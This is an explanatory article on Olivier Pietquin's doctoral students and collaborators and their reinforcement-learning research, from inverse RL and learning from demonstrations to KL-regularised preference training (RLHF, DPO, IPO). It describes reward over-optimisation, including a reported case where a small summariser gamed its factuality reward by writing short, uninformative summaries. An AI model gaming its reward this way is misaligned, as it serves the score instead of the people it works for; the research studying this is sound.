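# Olivier Pietquin's doctoral students and long-running collaborators

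## Who supervised whom, and the ideas needed to follow their work

Olivier Pietquin is a Belgian machine-learning researcher. Most of his work concerns reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program learns to choose actions that earn a high total numerical reward, and its use in systems that talk with people. He received his doctorate from the Faculté Polytechnique de Mons in 2004, with a thesis on how a dialogue system can learn its own strategy. He then taught at the Metz campus of Supélec, a French engineering school. Thesis jury records still listed him there in 2013, and by February 2016 he was a professor at the University of Lille. In 2016 he joined DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, as a research scientist. According to his Earth Species Project staff profile, *Olivier Pietquin*, he was also the first person hired in France by Google Brain, a separate Google laboratory,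 where he led research on RL and speech processing. A thesis jury record lists him there in December 2018. He later worked at Cohere, a company that develops language models, and is now Chief Scientist of the Earth Species Project, a nonprofit that applies machine learning to animal communication.

Matthieu Geist and Bilal Piot, two of Pietquin's longest-standing collaborators, began as his doctoral students. Pietquin co-authored 42 of the 50 international conference papers listed in Geist (2016), *Contrôle optimal et apprentissage automatique, applications aux interactions homme-machine*, including all 11 that Piot co-authored. Both later worked on training language models from human preferences, Piot at Google DeepMind and Geist at Cohere.

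### The theses

French doctoral supervision has three roles. The *directeur de thèse* is formally responsible for the thesis, a *co-directeur* is a second formal supervisor, and an *encadrant* (here "co-supervisor") advises the student day to day. Three different people held these roles for Geist's own doctorate, which he prepared between 2006 and 2009 while working for the steelmaker ArcelorMittal. Jean-Claude Vivalda of INRIA, the French national institute for computing research, was the director. Pietquin was co-director, and Gabriel Fricout, a research engineer at ArcelorMittal, was the *encadrant*.

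A thesis's official director may not be the person who guided the work most closely. In the acknowledgements of his thesis, *Optimisation des chaînes de production dans l’industrie sidérurgique*, Geist (2009) thanked Vivalda, the director, in one sentence, for trust and freedom. He devoted the long opening paragraph to Pietquin, for his ideas and advice, and for having shown Geist, then still an engineering student, that research was fun. Acknowledgements tend to be polite and are weak evidence of influence, but the director's name alone would not show that Pietquin brought Geist into the field.

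Geist's 2016 document is a habilitation, the qualification that normally allows a French academic to direct theses. Its list of the doctorates he helped supervise gives everyone's role in four of the six theses below. The theses' title pages supply or confirm most of the rest.

| Name | Thesis subject | Year | Director | Pietquin's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matthieu Geist | RL for production lines in the steel industry | 2009 | Jean-Claude Vivalda | Co-director |
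| Senthilkumar Chandramohan | Whether dialogue systems still need simulated users, and whether imitation can supply them | 2012 | Fabrice Lefèvre | Co-director |
| Lucie Daubigney | Handling uncertainty in spoken dialogue and tutoring systems | 2013 | Alain Dutech | Co-director |
| Edouard Klein | Inverse reinforcement learning | 2013 | Yann Guermeur | Co-supervisor, and examiner on the jury |
| Bilal Piot | Learning from expert demonstrations | 2014 | Olivier Pietquin | Director |
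| Merwan Barlier | The human's part in human-machine dialogue | 2018 | Olivier Pietquin | Director |

A thesis's title page does not reliably show who supervised the student (the *encadrant*). The title page of Klein (2013), *Contributions à l’apprentissage par renforcement inverse*, names Guermeur as director and Geist as co-director, and lists Pietquin as an examiner. The title page of Daubigney (2013), *Gestion de l’incertitude pour l’optimisation de systèmes interactifs*, lists Geist only as an examiner. Geist's habilitation lists both men as co-supervisors of both theses. Geist put his share of the supervision at about half for each of the four theses on his list (Chandramohan, Daubigney, Klein and Piot), but he was not the main director of any of them, probably because he had no habilitation until 2016. In this group, "Pietquin's student" often means a student whom Pietquin and Geist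 supervised together, with a colleague in Nancy or Avignon as the director of record.

Geist gave Piot's thesis two titles in the same document, though they agree on the subject and nobody disputes who directed it. The list of supervised doctorates calls it *Apprentissage par imitation et transfert de tâches pour des interactions homme-machine naturelles* (imitation learning and task transfer for natural human-machine interaction). The bibliography calls it *Apprentissage hors-ligne avec Démonstrations Expertes* (offline learning with expert demonstrations) and lists it as a 2014 thesis of the Université de Lorraine. The longer title may describe the project at its start and the bibliography entry the finished work, but that is a guess.

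By the time the last thesis in the table reached its jury, much of the group had left the universities. *Bridging the Gap Between Imitation Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Piot, Geist and Pietquin) lists Piot and Pietquin at both DeepMind and SequeL, the Lille research team on sequential learning. Barlier defended his thesis, *Sur le rôle de l’être humain dans le dialogue humain/machine* (Barlier, 2018), in Lille on 14 December 2018. Pietquin had continued to direct it after taking a job in industry, and by the defence he and Geist, who presided over the jury, were both at Google Brain. The thesis also lists an industrial supervisor, Romain Laroche, who had advised Barlier at the telecoms company Orange and had since moved to Microsoft Research. One of the two reviewers, Fabrice Lefèvre, had directed Chandramohan's thesis six years before.

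The table is certainly incomplete. The Mathematics Genealogy Project, a database of doctoral advisers that relies on volunteers for additions, has an entry titled *Olivier Pietquin* that lists two students who are not in the table, Alexandre Bérard (Lille, 2018) and Sarah Perrin (Lille, 2022). The entry omits everyone who is in the table, so its count is a poor guide to how many people he supervised. It also does not separate the three French roles. Florian Strub prepared a doctorate at Lille on dialogue about images, with Pietquin and Jérémie Mary as advisers, but "adviser" is an informal word that could cover any of the three roles.

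Julien Pérolat, Mathieu Seurin, Alice Martin, Nino Vieillard, Johan Ferret, Léonard Hussenot and Geoffrey Cideron have co-authored papers with Pietquin. Some of them may well have been his students, but joint papers don't establish this because senior researchers in this field routinely co-author papers with other people's students. For example, Piot and Klein had different thesis directors but co-authored three of the conference papers on Geist's list.

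### Reward, policy and value

Almost everything these people wrote, from the steel-industry thesis to the later work on language models, uses the same few ideas. A trainee cook making soup can illustrate all of them.

The *state* at any moment is what is in the pot and how long it has been on the heat. The cook picks an *action*, such as adding salt, waiting or serving. A *policy* is the rule the cook uses to pick actions, and it may involve chance ("if the soup tastes flat, add salt nine times out of ten"). After each action, the cook receives a *reward*, a number that measures how well that step went. Here the reward is zero until the diners eat the soup and give it a mark.

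The cook wants a good total, and a reward of zero for adding salt gives no hint whether salt was a good idea. The *value* of an action fills that gap. It is the total future reward to expect after taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy from then on:

Q(s, a) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ]

E stands for the average over all random outcomes, r₀ is the immediate reward, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the diners give their mark of 8 two steps after the salt is added. Adding salt then has a value of 0.9 × 0.9 × 8 = 6.48.

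The same number comes out of a shorter calculation. One step before the mark arrives, the value is 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, so the value of the salt is its own reward of zero plus 0.9 × 7.2. The identity behind this is the *Bellman equation*:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ Q(s′, a′) ]

where s′ and a′ are the next state and the next action. It lets a program learn values from single steps, without waiting for the end of the meal each time, and a great many RL algorithms consist of ways to make it hold approximately when there are too many states to list.

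Barlier's introduction explains why dialogue researchers took up RL. Without it, an expert has to write the policy by hand as a set of rules covering every situation, and the rules become harder to keep consistent as they multiply. With RL, the designer states only the goal, as a reward. But RL needs data, and in dialogue the "environment" is a person. Geist stressed that, as a result, recorded interactions are few and expensive, people are hard to simulate, and a real user soon tires of a system still learning by trial and error.

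### Learning from an expert

Sometimes an expert can do a task even though nobody can write down a reward for it. Klein made a practical argument for *imitation learning*, in which the expert only has to demonstrate the task. Without it, whoever programs a controller must understand the task, including its trade-offs and risks, and also know how to express them in the terms of an optimisation method, and few people can do both.

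The simplest way to imitate an expert is to treat the problem as classification. A program takes records of a chef at work, stored as pairs of state and action, and learns to predict the action from the state. This approach has the advantage that good classification methods already exist. Geist objected that in a control problem, the effect of an action matters more than the action itself. For example, a trainee who has learned from watching the chef to add salt at ten minutes will add it even if the stock is already salty.

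*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) tries to infer the purpose behind an expert's actions. *Batch, Off-policy and Model-Free Apprenticeship Learning* (Klein, Geist and Pietquin, 2011) gave the usual formulation, which assumes that the expert is maximising some reward and estimates that reward from examples of the expert's behaviour. Many methods also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of measurable features. For soup, these might be saltiness, thickness and time spent, and the method looks for weights that give the chef's way of cooking the highest reward. The trainee can then apply ordinary RL to the estimated reward, even in a kitchen where the chef never worked.

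In IRL, many different rewards can fit the same demonstrations. Even a reward of zero for everything fits them perfectly, because it makes every way of cooking equally good, including the chef's. Every IRL method therefore needs some extra principle for choosing among the rewards that fit, and much of the difference between methods is in that principle.

### Learning from comparisons

Both approaches fail when there is no obvious score and no expert for the program to copy. Barlier noted the lack of a score in 2018. A designer can check whether a dialogue system has done a definite job, such as booking an appointment, and reward it accordingly, but success may not be definable for a general personal assistant.

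*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) bases the reward on people's comparisons instead. Diners who can't explain what makes a soup good, or agree on what a mark of 7 means, can usually say which of two bowls they prefer. For a language model, the state is the user's request, the action is a whole answer, and the policy is the probability the model gives to each possible answer. The standard procedure has three steps.

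In the first, people see two answers to the same request and pick the better one, many thousands of times over.

The second step turns those choices into a score. Developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to give each answer a number r, usually on the assumption that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

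If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. With equal scores, it predicts an even split. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made. Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model. It makes the substantial assumption that all answers fall on a single scale, so it cannot represent a group that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

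The third step is RL, in which the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Left unchecked, this leads to *reward over-optimisation*, or reward hacking, where the score keeps rising while the quality that people care about stops rising or falls. Suppose the diners compared only mild soups and tended to prefer the saltier one. The reward model may then score brine higher still, though nobody has tasted any, and a cook who trusts the score will serve it.

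The usual defence is to charge the policy for moving away from where it started. With π for the policy in training and π_ref for a fixed reference, normally the model as it was before this step, training maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the request, y the answer, and KL the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average over the new policy's answers of log(π / π_ref). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. A cook who used to make soups A and B equally often, and now makes A nine times in ten, has moved by about 0.37. Barlier's thesis contains a relative of this idea, a penalty on how far a machine that interrupts two people pulls their conversation off its natural course.

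The number β controls how strongly the cook is penalized for departing from old habits. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the best policy has the cook make A about 88% of the time at β = 0.5 and about 98% at β = 0.25. As β approaches zero, so does the chance of making B, and the cook relies entirely on the reward model being right. With a very large β, the cook keeps the old habits and the diners' opinions have little effect. The formula does not give the right β, because that depends on how reliable the reward model's scores are for answers unlike those that people compared.

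## Learning from demonstrations and limiting policy change, 2006 to 2022

Pietquin, Geist and their students in Metz studied systems that interact with people: spoken dialogue systems that give tourist information or book tickets, tutoring systems that choose a student's next lesson or test, and avatars that decide when to laugh during a game. Data from real people were scarce for all three.

Dialogue researchers usually got around the shortage by training their systems with simulated users. The Metz group tried to learn directly from recorded conversations, including "Wizard of Oz" sessions, in which a hidden human plays the machine. Geist's doctoral work also aimed to get more out of each observation. His method, Kalman Temporal Differences, treats the parameters of a value function as hidden quantities and each reward as noisy evidence about them. It also measures uncertainty, which helps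 a system decide when an experiment is worth the risk.

Even a data-efficient reinforcement learning algorithm needs a reward to learn from. Geist found a reward fairly natural to define for dialogue and tutoring, but not for laughter, since nobody knows how much to reward a well-timed laugh. He gave this as the motive for the group's work on imitation and IRL, which it applied to laughter in Ilhaire, a European project that ran from 2012 to 2014. Laughter was probably not the only motive, since Klein began his thesis on IRL in 2010, two years before Ilhaire, and the group also used IRL to imitate the users of dialogue systems.

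### SCIRL: a reward from a classifier

Most IRL methods of the time guessed a reward, solved the whole RL problem for it, compared the resulting behaviour with the expert's, then adjusted the guess and started again. Klein looked for the bottleneck with a pole-balancing task in which the expert supplied 100 samples, or ten seconds of balancing. He ran one of these IRL methods with his own estimate of the expert's expected behaviour, and again with a much better estimate supplied from outside. The two versions performed alike, and both did well only when they had enough random data to solve the RL problem, so the bottleneck was the data needed to solve it repeatedly.

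In 2012 Klein, Geist and colleagues, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification*, removed that step. Their algorithm, SCIRL, starts from the usual weighted sum of state features, R(s) = w · φ(s). The value of an action under the expert's policy is then a weighted sum as well, with the same weights:

Q(s, a) = w · μ(s, a)

Here μ(s, a) is the *feature expectation*, the expected discounted total of each feature after taking action a in state s and then behaving like the expert. It depends on how the expert behaves and how the world responds, but not on the reward, so a program can estimate it once from the demonstrations.

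SCIRL then trains an ordinary classifier to predict the expert's action from the state, with w · μ(s, a) as the score of each action. Suppose the features are speed and collisions, and the expert brakes. Braking leads to a future total of 3 units of speed and no collisions, while accelerating would lead to 5 units of speed and 0.8 collisions. Braking gets the higher score only if 3w₁ > 5w₁ + 0.8w₂, so if speed has a weight of 1, collisions must have a weight below −2.5. Every recorded decision adds constraints like this one. If the classifier satisfies them all, the expert's action always has the highest value under the reward w · φ(s), which makes the expert's policy optimal for that reward.

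Klein and his co-authors also proved a bound on how far the expert falls short of optimal under the reward that SCIRL returns. The bound shrinks as the classifier's error rate and the error in the estimated feature expectations fall. SCIRL is unlikely to return a reward of zero for everything, which fits any demonstration, because the classifier would then be guessing at random.

SCIRL's experiments relied on a shortcut that its theory doesn't cover. Demonstrations don't show what would have happened if the expert had acted differently, so SCIRL assumes that a wrong action only delays the expert by one step. Under this assumption, μ for any other action is γ times μ for the expert's action. Klein compared the wrong action to a passenger's brief nudge of the wheel in a driving-school car, which an expert driver corrects at once. He warned that the assumption would probably fail where one mistake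 is irrecoverable.

One test used a simulated three-lane highway with 729 states. The expert's hidden reward favoured speed and punished leaving the road and, more heavily, collisions. SCIRL received between 9 and 400 recorded transitions, and the team repeated each test 50 times. With about 100 transitions, it matched an older method that had full knowledge of the simulator and solved the RL problem 70 times. Both came close to the expert. A plain classifier with 400 transitions did worse than SCIRL with about ten.

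Klein's thesis added the mountain-car problem, in which a car has to get out of a valley. The demonstrations included no situations where the car was near the goal but moving away from it, while the tests could start the car anywhere. With 30 expert samples, SCIRL already did better than a plain classifier or another IRL method, relative entropy IRL, did with any number up to 300. Once the data included one complete run, SCIRL's policy was almost as good as the expert's. Relative entropy IRL also used 1,000 random trajectories of five steps each. SCIRL did not use these to find its reward, but Klein needed them afterwards to solve the RL problem once and turn that reward into a policy.

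The thesis contains a second algorithm, which runs the Bellman equation backwards. It trains any classifier that scores actions, treats the scores q as if they were Q-values, and computes the reward that would make them consistent:

r = q(s, a) − γ q(s′, a′)

where a′ is the classifier's choice in the next state. A second model then learns to predict r for other states and actions. This method has no need of feature expectations, so it works with almost any off-the-shelf classifier.

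### When a reward is worth estimating

Estimating a reward is worthwhile only if it leads to better behaviour than copying the expert would. In *Learning from Demonstrations* (2013), Piot, Geist and Pietquin tested that assumption on their own algorithm, SCIRL. In theory, copying the expert with a plain classifier had the stronger guarantee. The limit they derived on how much worse than the expert a classifier can be was tighter than the corresponding limit for SCIRL, which has extra sources of error. But these are worst-case limits, and a method with a looser one can still do better in practice.

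They therefore generated 100 random decision problems, each with 50 to 100 states, and varied the hidden reward the expert was maximising. When every combination of state and action had its own random reward, the classifier outperformed the IRL methods as the data grew. The IRL methods did better when at most one combination in fifty carried a reward, and their advantage grew when the reward depended only on the state. Piot and his co-authors suggested that with rewards everywhere, a good choice depends little on the distant future, so the classifier loses little by ignoring it. When rewards are rare, one wrong action can lead away from all of them.

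Piot and colleagues also changed the probabilities of moving between states after the demonstrations. When rewards were rare or depended only on the state, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods with enough data beat even a perfect copy of the expert's old policy, because the estimated reward still described the task and could be used to compute a new policy. This is the best argument for IRL in this body of work, although the problems were tiny and the solver was given the exact new probabilities. The researchers had no proof of why the type of reward mattered so much.

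### Demonstrations and rewards together

Sometimes a system has both a reward and some demonstrations. Piot, Geist and Pietquin, in *Boosted Bellman Residual Minimization Handling Expert Demonstrations* (2014), combined them in a single quantity to minimise. One part measures how badly the Q-function violates the Bellman equation on recorded transitions. The other is a *margin loss*, which compares the expert's action a_E with its best competitor in each demonstrated state:

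max over a of [ Q(s, a) + l(a_E, a) ] − Q(s, a_E)

The margin l is zero for the expert's action and positive for every other action. If the expert's action has a value of 5, another action has a value of 4.7 and the margin is 0.8, the loss is (4.7 + 0.8) − 5 = 0.5. The loss reaches zero once the other action's value drops to 4.2. Because experts make mistakes, the method penalises violations of the margin but does not forbid them.

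The only earlier algorithm for this problem, APID, added the same loss while evaluating its current policy. Early in training, that policy may be very different from the expert's, so the loss and the evaluation conflict. Piot and his co-authors instead used the Bellman equation for the optimal policy, which a good expert roughly satisfies. This made the minimisation harder, with possible false minima, which they handled by building the Q-function from 30 small decision trees.

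On random problems, their method only matched APID, though both beat learning from rewards alone or from demonstrations alone. On the highway problem, it clearly did better than APID. Piot and colleagues attributed this to their method's trees, which can pick out the few features that matter, whereas APID had to fill a table of 3,645 entries from little data. The highway result therefore partly reflects the use of trees instead of a table.

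Piot and Pietquin took the margin loss with them to DeepMind. In *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) added the loss to DQN and credited it to the 2014 paper. DQN is a DeepMind method in which a neural network learns Q-values for Atari games from the screen. The new algorithm, DQfD, first trains only on recorded human play and then plays for itself.

The margin loss matters most in the first phase. A human player tries only a few of the possible actions in any situation, so the network's values for the rest are arbitrary. The Bellman equation uses the highest value in the next state, which may well be one of these arbitrary values, and training then spreads it to earlier states. The margin loss pushes the values of untried actions below that of the demonstrated one. DQfD applies it only to human data, so the agent can still depart from the human's choices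 when it learns from its own experience that another action is better.

Hester's team tested DQfD on 42 games. One person played each game between three and twelve times, which gave 5,574 to 75,472 transitions per game. Over the first million steps DQfD outscored a strong version of DQN without demonstrations on 41 of the 42 games, and the other agent needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD beat the best human demonstration in 14 games, while pure imitation fell short of the human in every one. It also set records in 11 games:

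| Game | DQfD | Previous best |
|---|---|---|
| Hero | 105,929 | 23,038 |
| Private Eye | 40,908 | 15,807 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,740 | 3,706 |
| Pitfall | 51 | 0 |

The earlier record-holders were trained without demonstrations, so DQfD's higher scores were partly due to the extra data. In a fairer test on two of the games, DQfD beat three other algorithms that were given the same recordings. DQfD's records have long since been broken. In 2020 Agent57, a DeepMind agent that Piot helped to develop, passed the standard human score on all 57 games of the usual Atari set.

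### Keeping a new policy close to an old one

A margin loss protects against estimation errors only in situations that an expert has visited. Elsewhere, a policy that switches to whichever action has the highest estimated value will also pick actions whose values are overestimated. *Regularisation* penalises such switches.

In 2019 Geist, Bruno Scherrer and Pietquin published a general theory of regularised Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process is the formal model of states, actions and rewards used in RL. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025) defines the regularised version as one in which each step also carries a penalty based on a strongly convex function of the policy's action probabilities. Such a function curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount, which guarantees a single best set of probabilities in each state. Several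 RL algorithms already used such penalties, some to keep a policy random and others to keep it close to the previous policy. Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin treated these algorithms as cases of one scheme and showed that a modified Bellman equation still works for all of them.

The KL penalty is the case that matters most for language models. Written out for a single request, as a sum over the possible answers y, the penalised reward to maximise is

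Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

Because r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

−β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / [ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) ] )

The terms in square brackets don't add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing each by their sum, Z, makes them so and defines a new policy:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

In terms of π*, the quantity to maximise becomes

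β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two policies are identical, so the maximum is at π = π*. The best policy, π*, is the reference policy with each probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and the results rescaled to add up to 1.

Take two answers that the reference policy gives equally often, with rewards of 1 and 0, and let β be 0.5. The multipliers are exp(2) ≈ 7.39 and exp(0) = 1. The products are 3.69 and 0.5, and dividing by their sum, 4.19, gives probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. Moving less than this, or more, gives a lower total:

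| Probability of the better answer | Expected reward | Penalty (β × KL) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

Adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing, because only their difference matters. If the reference policy gives an answer zero probability, the answer keeps zero probability however high its reward, so this kind of training can only reweight what the model could already produce. For a language model, Z is a sum over every possible text, so nobody can compute it directly. The preference losses of the 2020s avoid this problem by rearranging the same formula.

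In a task with many steps, Q-values take the place of the reward, and the previous policy can serve as the reference. Each update then multiplies the old policy by exp(Q/β). After many updates, the policy depends on the sum of all the Q-functions, so errors with opposite signs partly cancel. Nino Vieillard, Tadashi Kozuno, Scherrer, Pietquin, Rémi Munos and Geist analysed this averaging effect in 2020.

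The same year, Vieillard, Pietquin and Geist found a very simple way to get it. Their method, Munchausen RL, adds a multiple of the log-probability of the chosen action to the reward, so the agent gets less reward for actions that its current policy makes unlikely. The name refers to the baron who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair.

The connection with the KL penalty takes one line. Suppose an agent picks actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/τ), where τ is a small constant, and Q contains the added term τ log π_old. Then

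exp(Q/τ) = π_old × exp(Q′/τ)

where Q′ is Q without the added term. This is the formula for π* again, with the old policy as the reference, and the program never has to compute a KL divergence. In practice the authors added slightly less than the full term, which mixes in some pressure towards randomness. With this change, plain DQN became competitive with much more elaborate Atari agents, and a stronger base algorithm with the same change beat Rainbow, then a standard benchmark agent. *ShiQ* (2025), a later method for training language models, cites both 2020 papers.

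### Agents that stop using ordinary language

Strub's work brought these questions to language. In 2017 Harm de Vries, Strub, Pietquin and colleagues introduced GuessWhat?!, a game in which one player is secretly assigned an object in a photograph. The other player asks yes-or-no questions ("Is it a person?", "Is it on the left?") and then guesses the object. They collected a large set of games between humans, from which a program can learn to ask questions by imitation. The game also provides a clear reward, which the laughing avatar lacked, because the guess is either right or wrong. Strub, Piot, Pietquin and others used that reward the same year to train the questioner further with RL.

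Rewarding correct guesses does not ensure good English, because two programs that learn together can get the full reward using any code they share. In a translation game, for example, one program turns French into English, a second turns that English into German, and both are rewarded only for the quality of the German. The English can become ungrammatical, or its words can change meaning, while the German keeps improving. Researchers call this *language drift*, and it is closely related to reward over-optimisation.

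Researchers have had to measure drift indirectly. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), a review of the field, lists measures such as overlap with human reference texts and the probability that a separate language model assigns to the agents' sentences. Each measure captures only part of what makes a sentence ordinary English; for example, a word can change its meaning without making the sentence less fluent.

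Yuchen Lu, Strub, Pietquin and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020). Their method starts with a "seed" model trained on human language and copies it to make a teacher. The teacher trains on the task for a while and may begin to drift. It then produces a batch of examples, which the original model, the student, learns to imitate. The student becomes the next teacher, and the cycle repeats. The idea comes from theories of how human languages stay regular as each generation learns from the last. In these theories, a learner who hears only a limited sample tends to pick up its consistent patterns and miss the oddities.

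In their experiments, the method beat standard baselines at the task and at preserving the structure of the language. It relies on imitation to filter out the drift in each round, rather than directly penalising distance from the human-trained model as a KL penalty would. A follow-up the same year added direct training on human text to the cycle and tested the combination on a translation game. The experiments used small, controlled games, and Lu and his co-authors left complex dialogue for future work.

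## Preference training at Google DeepMind from 2023

In April 2023 Google merged Google Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind. Several of Pietquin's former students and co-authors published work on language models there and continued to use the KL penalty from their earlier research. Three of their papers, on factual summaries, learning directly from preferences and more robust reward models, cite the 2019 theory of regularised decision processes by Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin. Of the three, Pietquin co-wrote only the paper on summaries.

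### Rewarding summaries that the article supports

Language models that summarise news often add details the article doesn't contain. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret et al., 2023) used RL to reduce this. Cideron, Geist, Hussenot, Vieillard and Pietquin were among the co-authors. The reward came from a *textual entailment* classifier, a model that estimates how likely one text is to follow from another. Such classifiers already existed, so people didn't have to compare summaries by hand.

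The summariser writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gets the classifier's verdict only at the end. Each token also carries a KL term, which compares the policy in training with the same summariser before RL. Over a whole summary, the total is

(1 − α) log P(article entails summary) + α Σ log( π_ref(token) / π(token) )

Suppose a rewrite raises the probability of entailment from 0.5 to 0.9, but the policy has to double the probability of several tokens to produce it. With the penalty weight α set to 0.1, the rewrite adds 0.53 to the reward and each of those tokens subtracts 0.07, so the reward still rises with up to seven of them. With α = 0.2, the limit is three. Roit's team trained one model at each setting, and the one with α = 0.1 also sampled its words more randomly.

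They chose XSum, a dataset of about 200,000 BBC articles in which each article's opening sentence is removed and used as its summary. Openings often contain facts that appear nowhere else in the article, and earlier researchers had found that the remaining text supports only about 20% of these summaries. A model trained to imitate them therefore learns to add information that isn't in the article.

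Two of the baselines used the same classifier without RL. In the first, the team deleted every training example that the classifier rejected, which left 60% of the data. In the second, they kept all the examples but labelled each as supported or unsupported, then asked the trained model for supported summaries. The classifier accepted 71.6% of the labelled model's output. Human raters did not see that model, but they judged the others on 100 articles, with three raters per summary and instructions to answer "no" for any slight fault:

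| Training | Supported (classifier) | Supported (people) | Salient (people) | Concise (people) | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 63.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% | 21.7 |
| Imitation, filtered data | 74.5% | 31.3% | 61.3% | 34.3% | 20.7 |
| RL, α = 0.2 | 83.2% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% | 20.1 |
| RL, α = 0.1 | 94.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% | 17.7 |

The BBC's own opening sentences scored 23.6% for support. Reinforcement learning also did better than CLIFF, an earlier method for factual summaries, when both used smaller models.

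Human raters accepted far fewer summaries than the classifier did. The gap was about 37 points for plain imitation and 38 for the lightly penalised RL model, so reward over-optimisation can't explain most of it. The classifier misses some errors. Of the 39 summaries from the best model that most raters rejected, 28 contained a small invention, such as a job title for a man whom the article only named, and the classifier had accepted most of these. Roit and colleagues acknowledged that RL cannot remove errors that the classifier doesn't detect.

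The improvement came with some loss of detail. The best model's summaries were 18% shorter than those of plain imitation. The team also examined 60 summaries from the α = 0.2 model whose verdict had changed during training. In 27 of them the model had dropped a detail, such as the reason for an arrest, and in 13 it had become vaguer, for example by saying that astronauts had "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida". Raters still found the RL summaries more salient, so the loss of detail was probably worthwhile for single-sentence summaries.

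When the summariser had 220 million parameters instead of 11 billion, it learned to write summaries half as long as the originals, because a summary that says little is rarely wrong. Roit and colleagues concluded that "higher-capacity models are essential to prevent reward hacking". One explanation they offered is that the KL penalty depends on the quality of its reference model, and a larger reference model gives uninformative summaries a lower probability.

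They also compared their method with published RLHF summaries of Reddit posts. The entailment classifier accepted 99.4% of their summaries and 94.6% of the RLHF ones, but a higher score was expected because their model had been trained with that classifier as its reward. Their summaries also scored higher on a separate question-answering measure, 77.6 to 74.2. No people judged the two sets of summaries side by side.

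### When one answer always wins

Most tasks have no ready-made classifier, so developers go back to human comparisons. In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues published *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which needs neither a reward model nor RL. It rearranges the formula for the best KL-penalised policy to express an answer's reward as β log(π/π_ref) plus a constant that can't be computed in practice. The constant is the same for every answer to a given request, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's.

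Since the Bradley-Terry model needs only that difference, DPO can fit people's choices by adjusting the language model itself. For a winning answer w and a losing answer l, define the gap

h = log( π(w) / π_ref(w) ) − log( π(l) / π_ref(l) )

which measures how far training has shifted the odds towards the winner. DPO minimises −log σ(τh), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) and τ is the strength of the KL penalty, written β until now.

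Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland, Piot and colleagues (2024) found in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the penalty for departing from the reference policy stops working when everyone prefers one answer to another. Under Bradley-Terry, if 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the difference in reward is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. At 99% it is 4.60. At 100% it is infinite, because σ(z) approaches 1 but doesn't reach it for any finite z. The best policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of A over B by exp(difference/τ), where τ is the weight of the penalty. An infinite difference divided by any τ is still infinite, so the policy never gives answer B, however heavy the penalty.

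Unanimity is common in preference datasets. Developers often collect only one comparison for a pair of answers, so the observed preference must be 0% or 100%. Even with three raters who each have an 80% chance of choosing answer A, all three will choose it about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

Ordinary RLHF should suffer less because its reward model fits the data imperfectly. The reward model's scores stay finite, partly because developers deliberately restrain them, so the KL penalty still has some effect. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

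Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues kept the KL penalty and dropped the conversion into rewards. RLHF and DPO, in their analysis, both maximise log(q/(1 − q)), where q is the rate at which people prefer an answer. On that scale, going from 99% to 99.9% counts almost six times as much as going from 50% to 60%. Their own method maximises q itself, which can't exceed 1. They named it *identity preference optimisation* (IPO), after the mathematician's term for a function that leaves its input unchanged. Its loss for each comparison is

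( h − 1/(2τ) )²

With τ = 0.1, the target is 5. If the reference model gave both answers the same probability, the trained model should make the winner e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as the loser. With τ = 1, the target falls to 0.5 and the ratio to about 1.65. Overshooting the target raises the loss as much as falling short by the same amount, whereas the DPO loss keeps shrinking as h grows.

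When people disagree, some comparisons pull h towards 5 and others towards −5, and the average loss is lowest in between. For two answers and τ = 0.1, the methods aim for these gaps:

| Share of people who prefer A | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | infinite | 5.0 |

They tested this on toy problems with three or four possible answers and no language model. In one, the data were three comparisons: A beat B, A beat C, and B beat C. DPO always chose A at every value of τ they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when τ was large. In another, people preferred the first answer to the second 99% of the time but usually preferred the third and fourth answers to the first. The fourth beat each of the others 75% of the time. At τ = 0.1, DPO chose the first answer because of its 99% win over the second, and IPO chose the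 fourth.

### How IPO has fared since

The analysis of the problem has held up better than the proposed solution, IPO. IPO is a reasonable method, but it has no consistent advantage over DPO on real language models.

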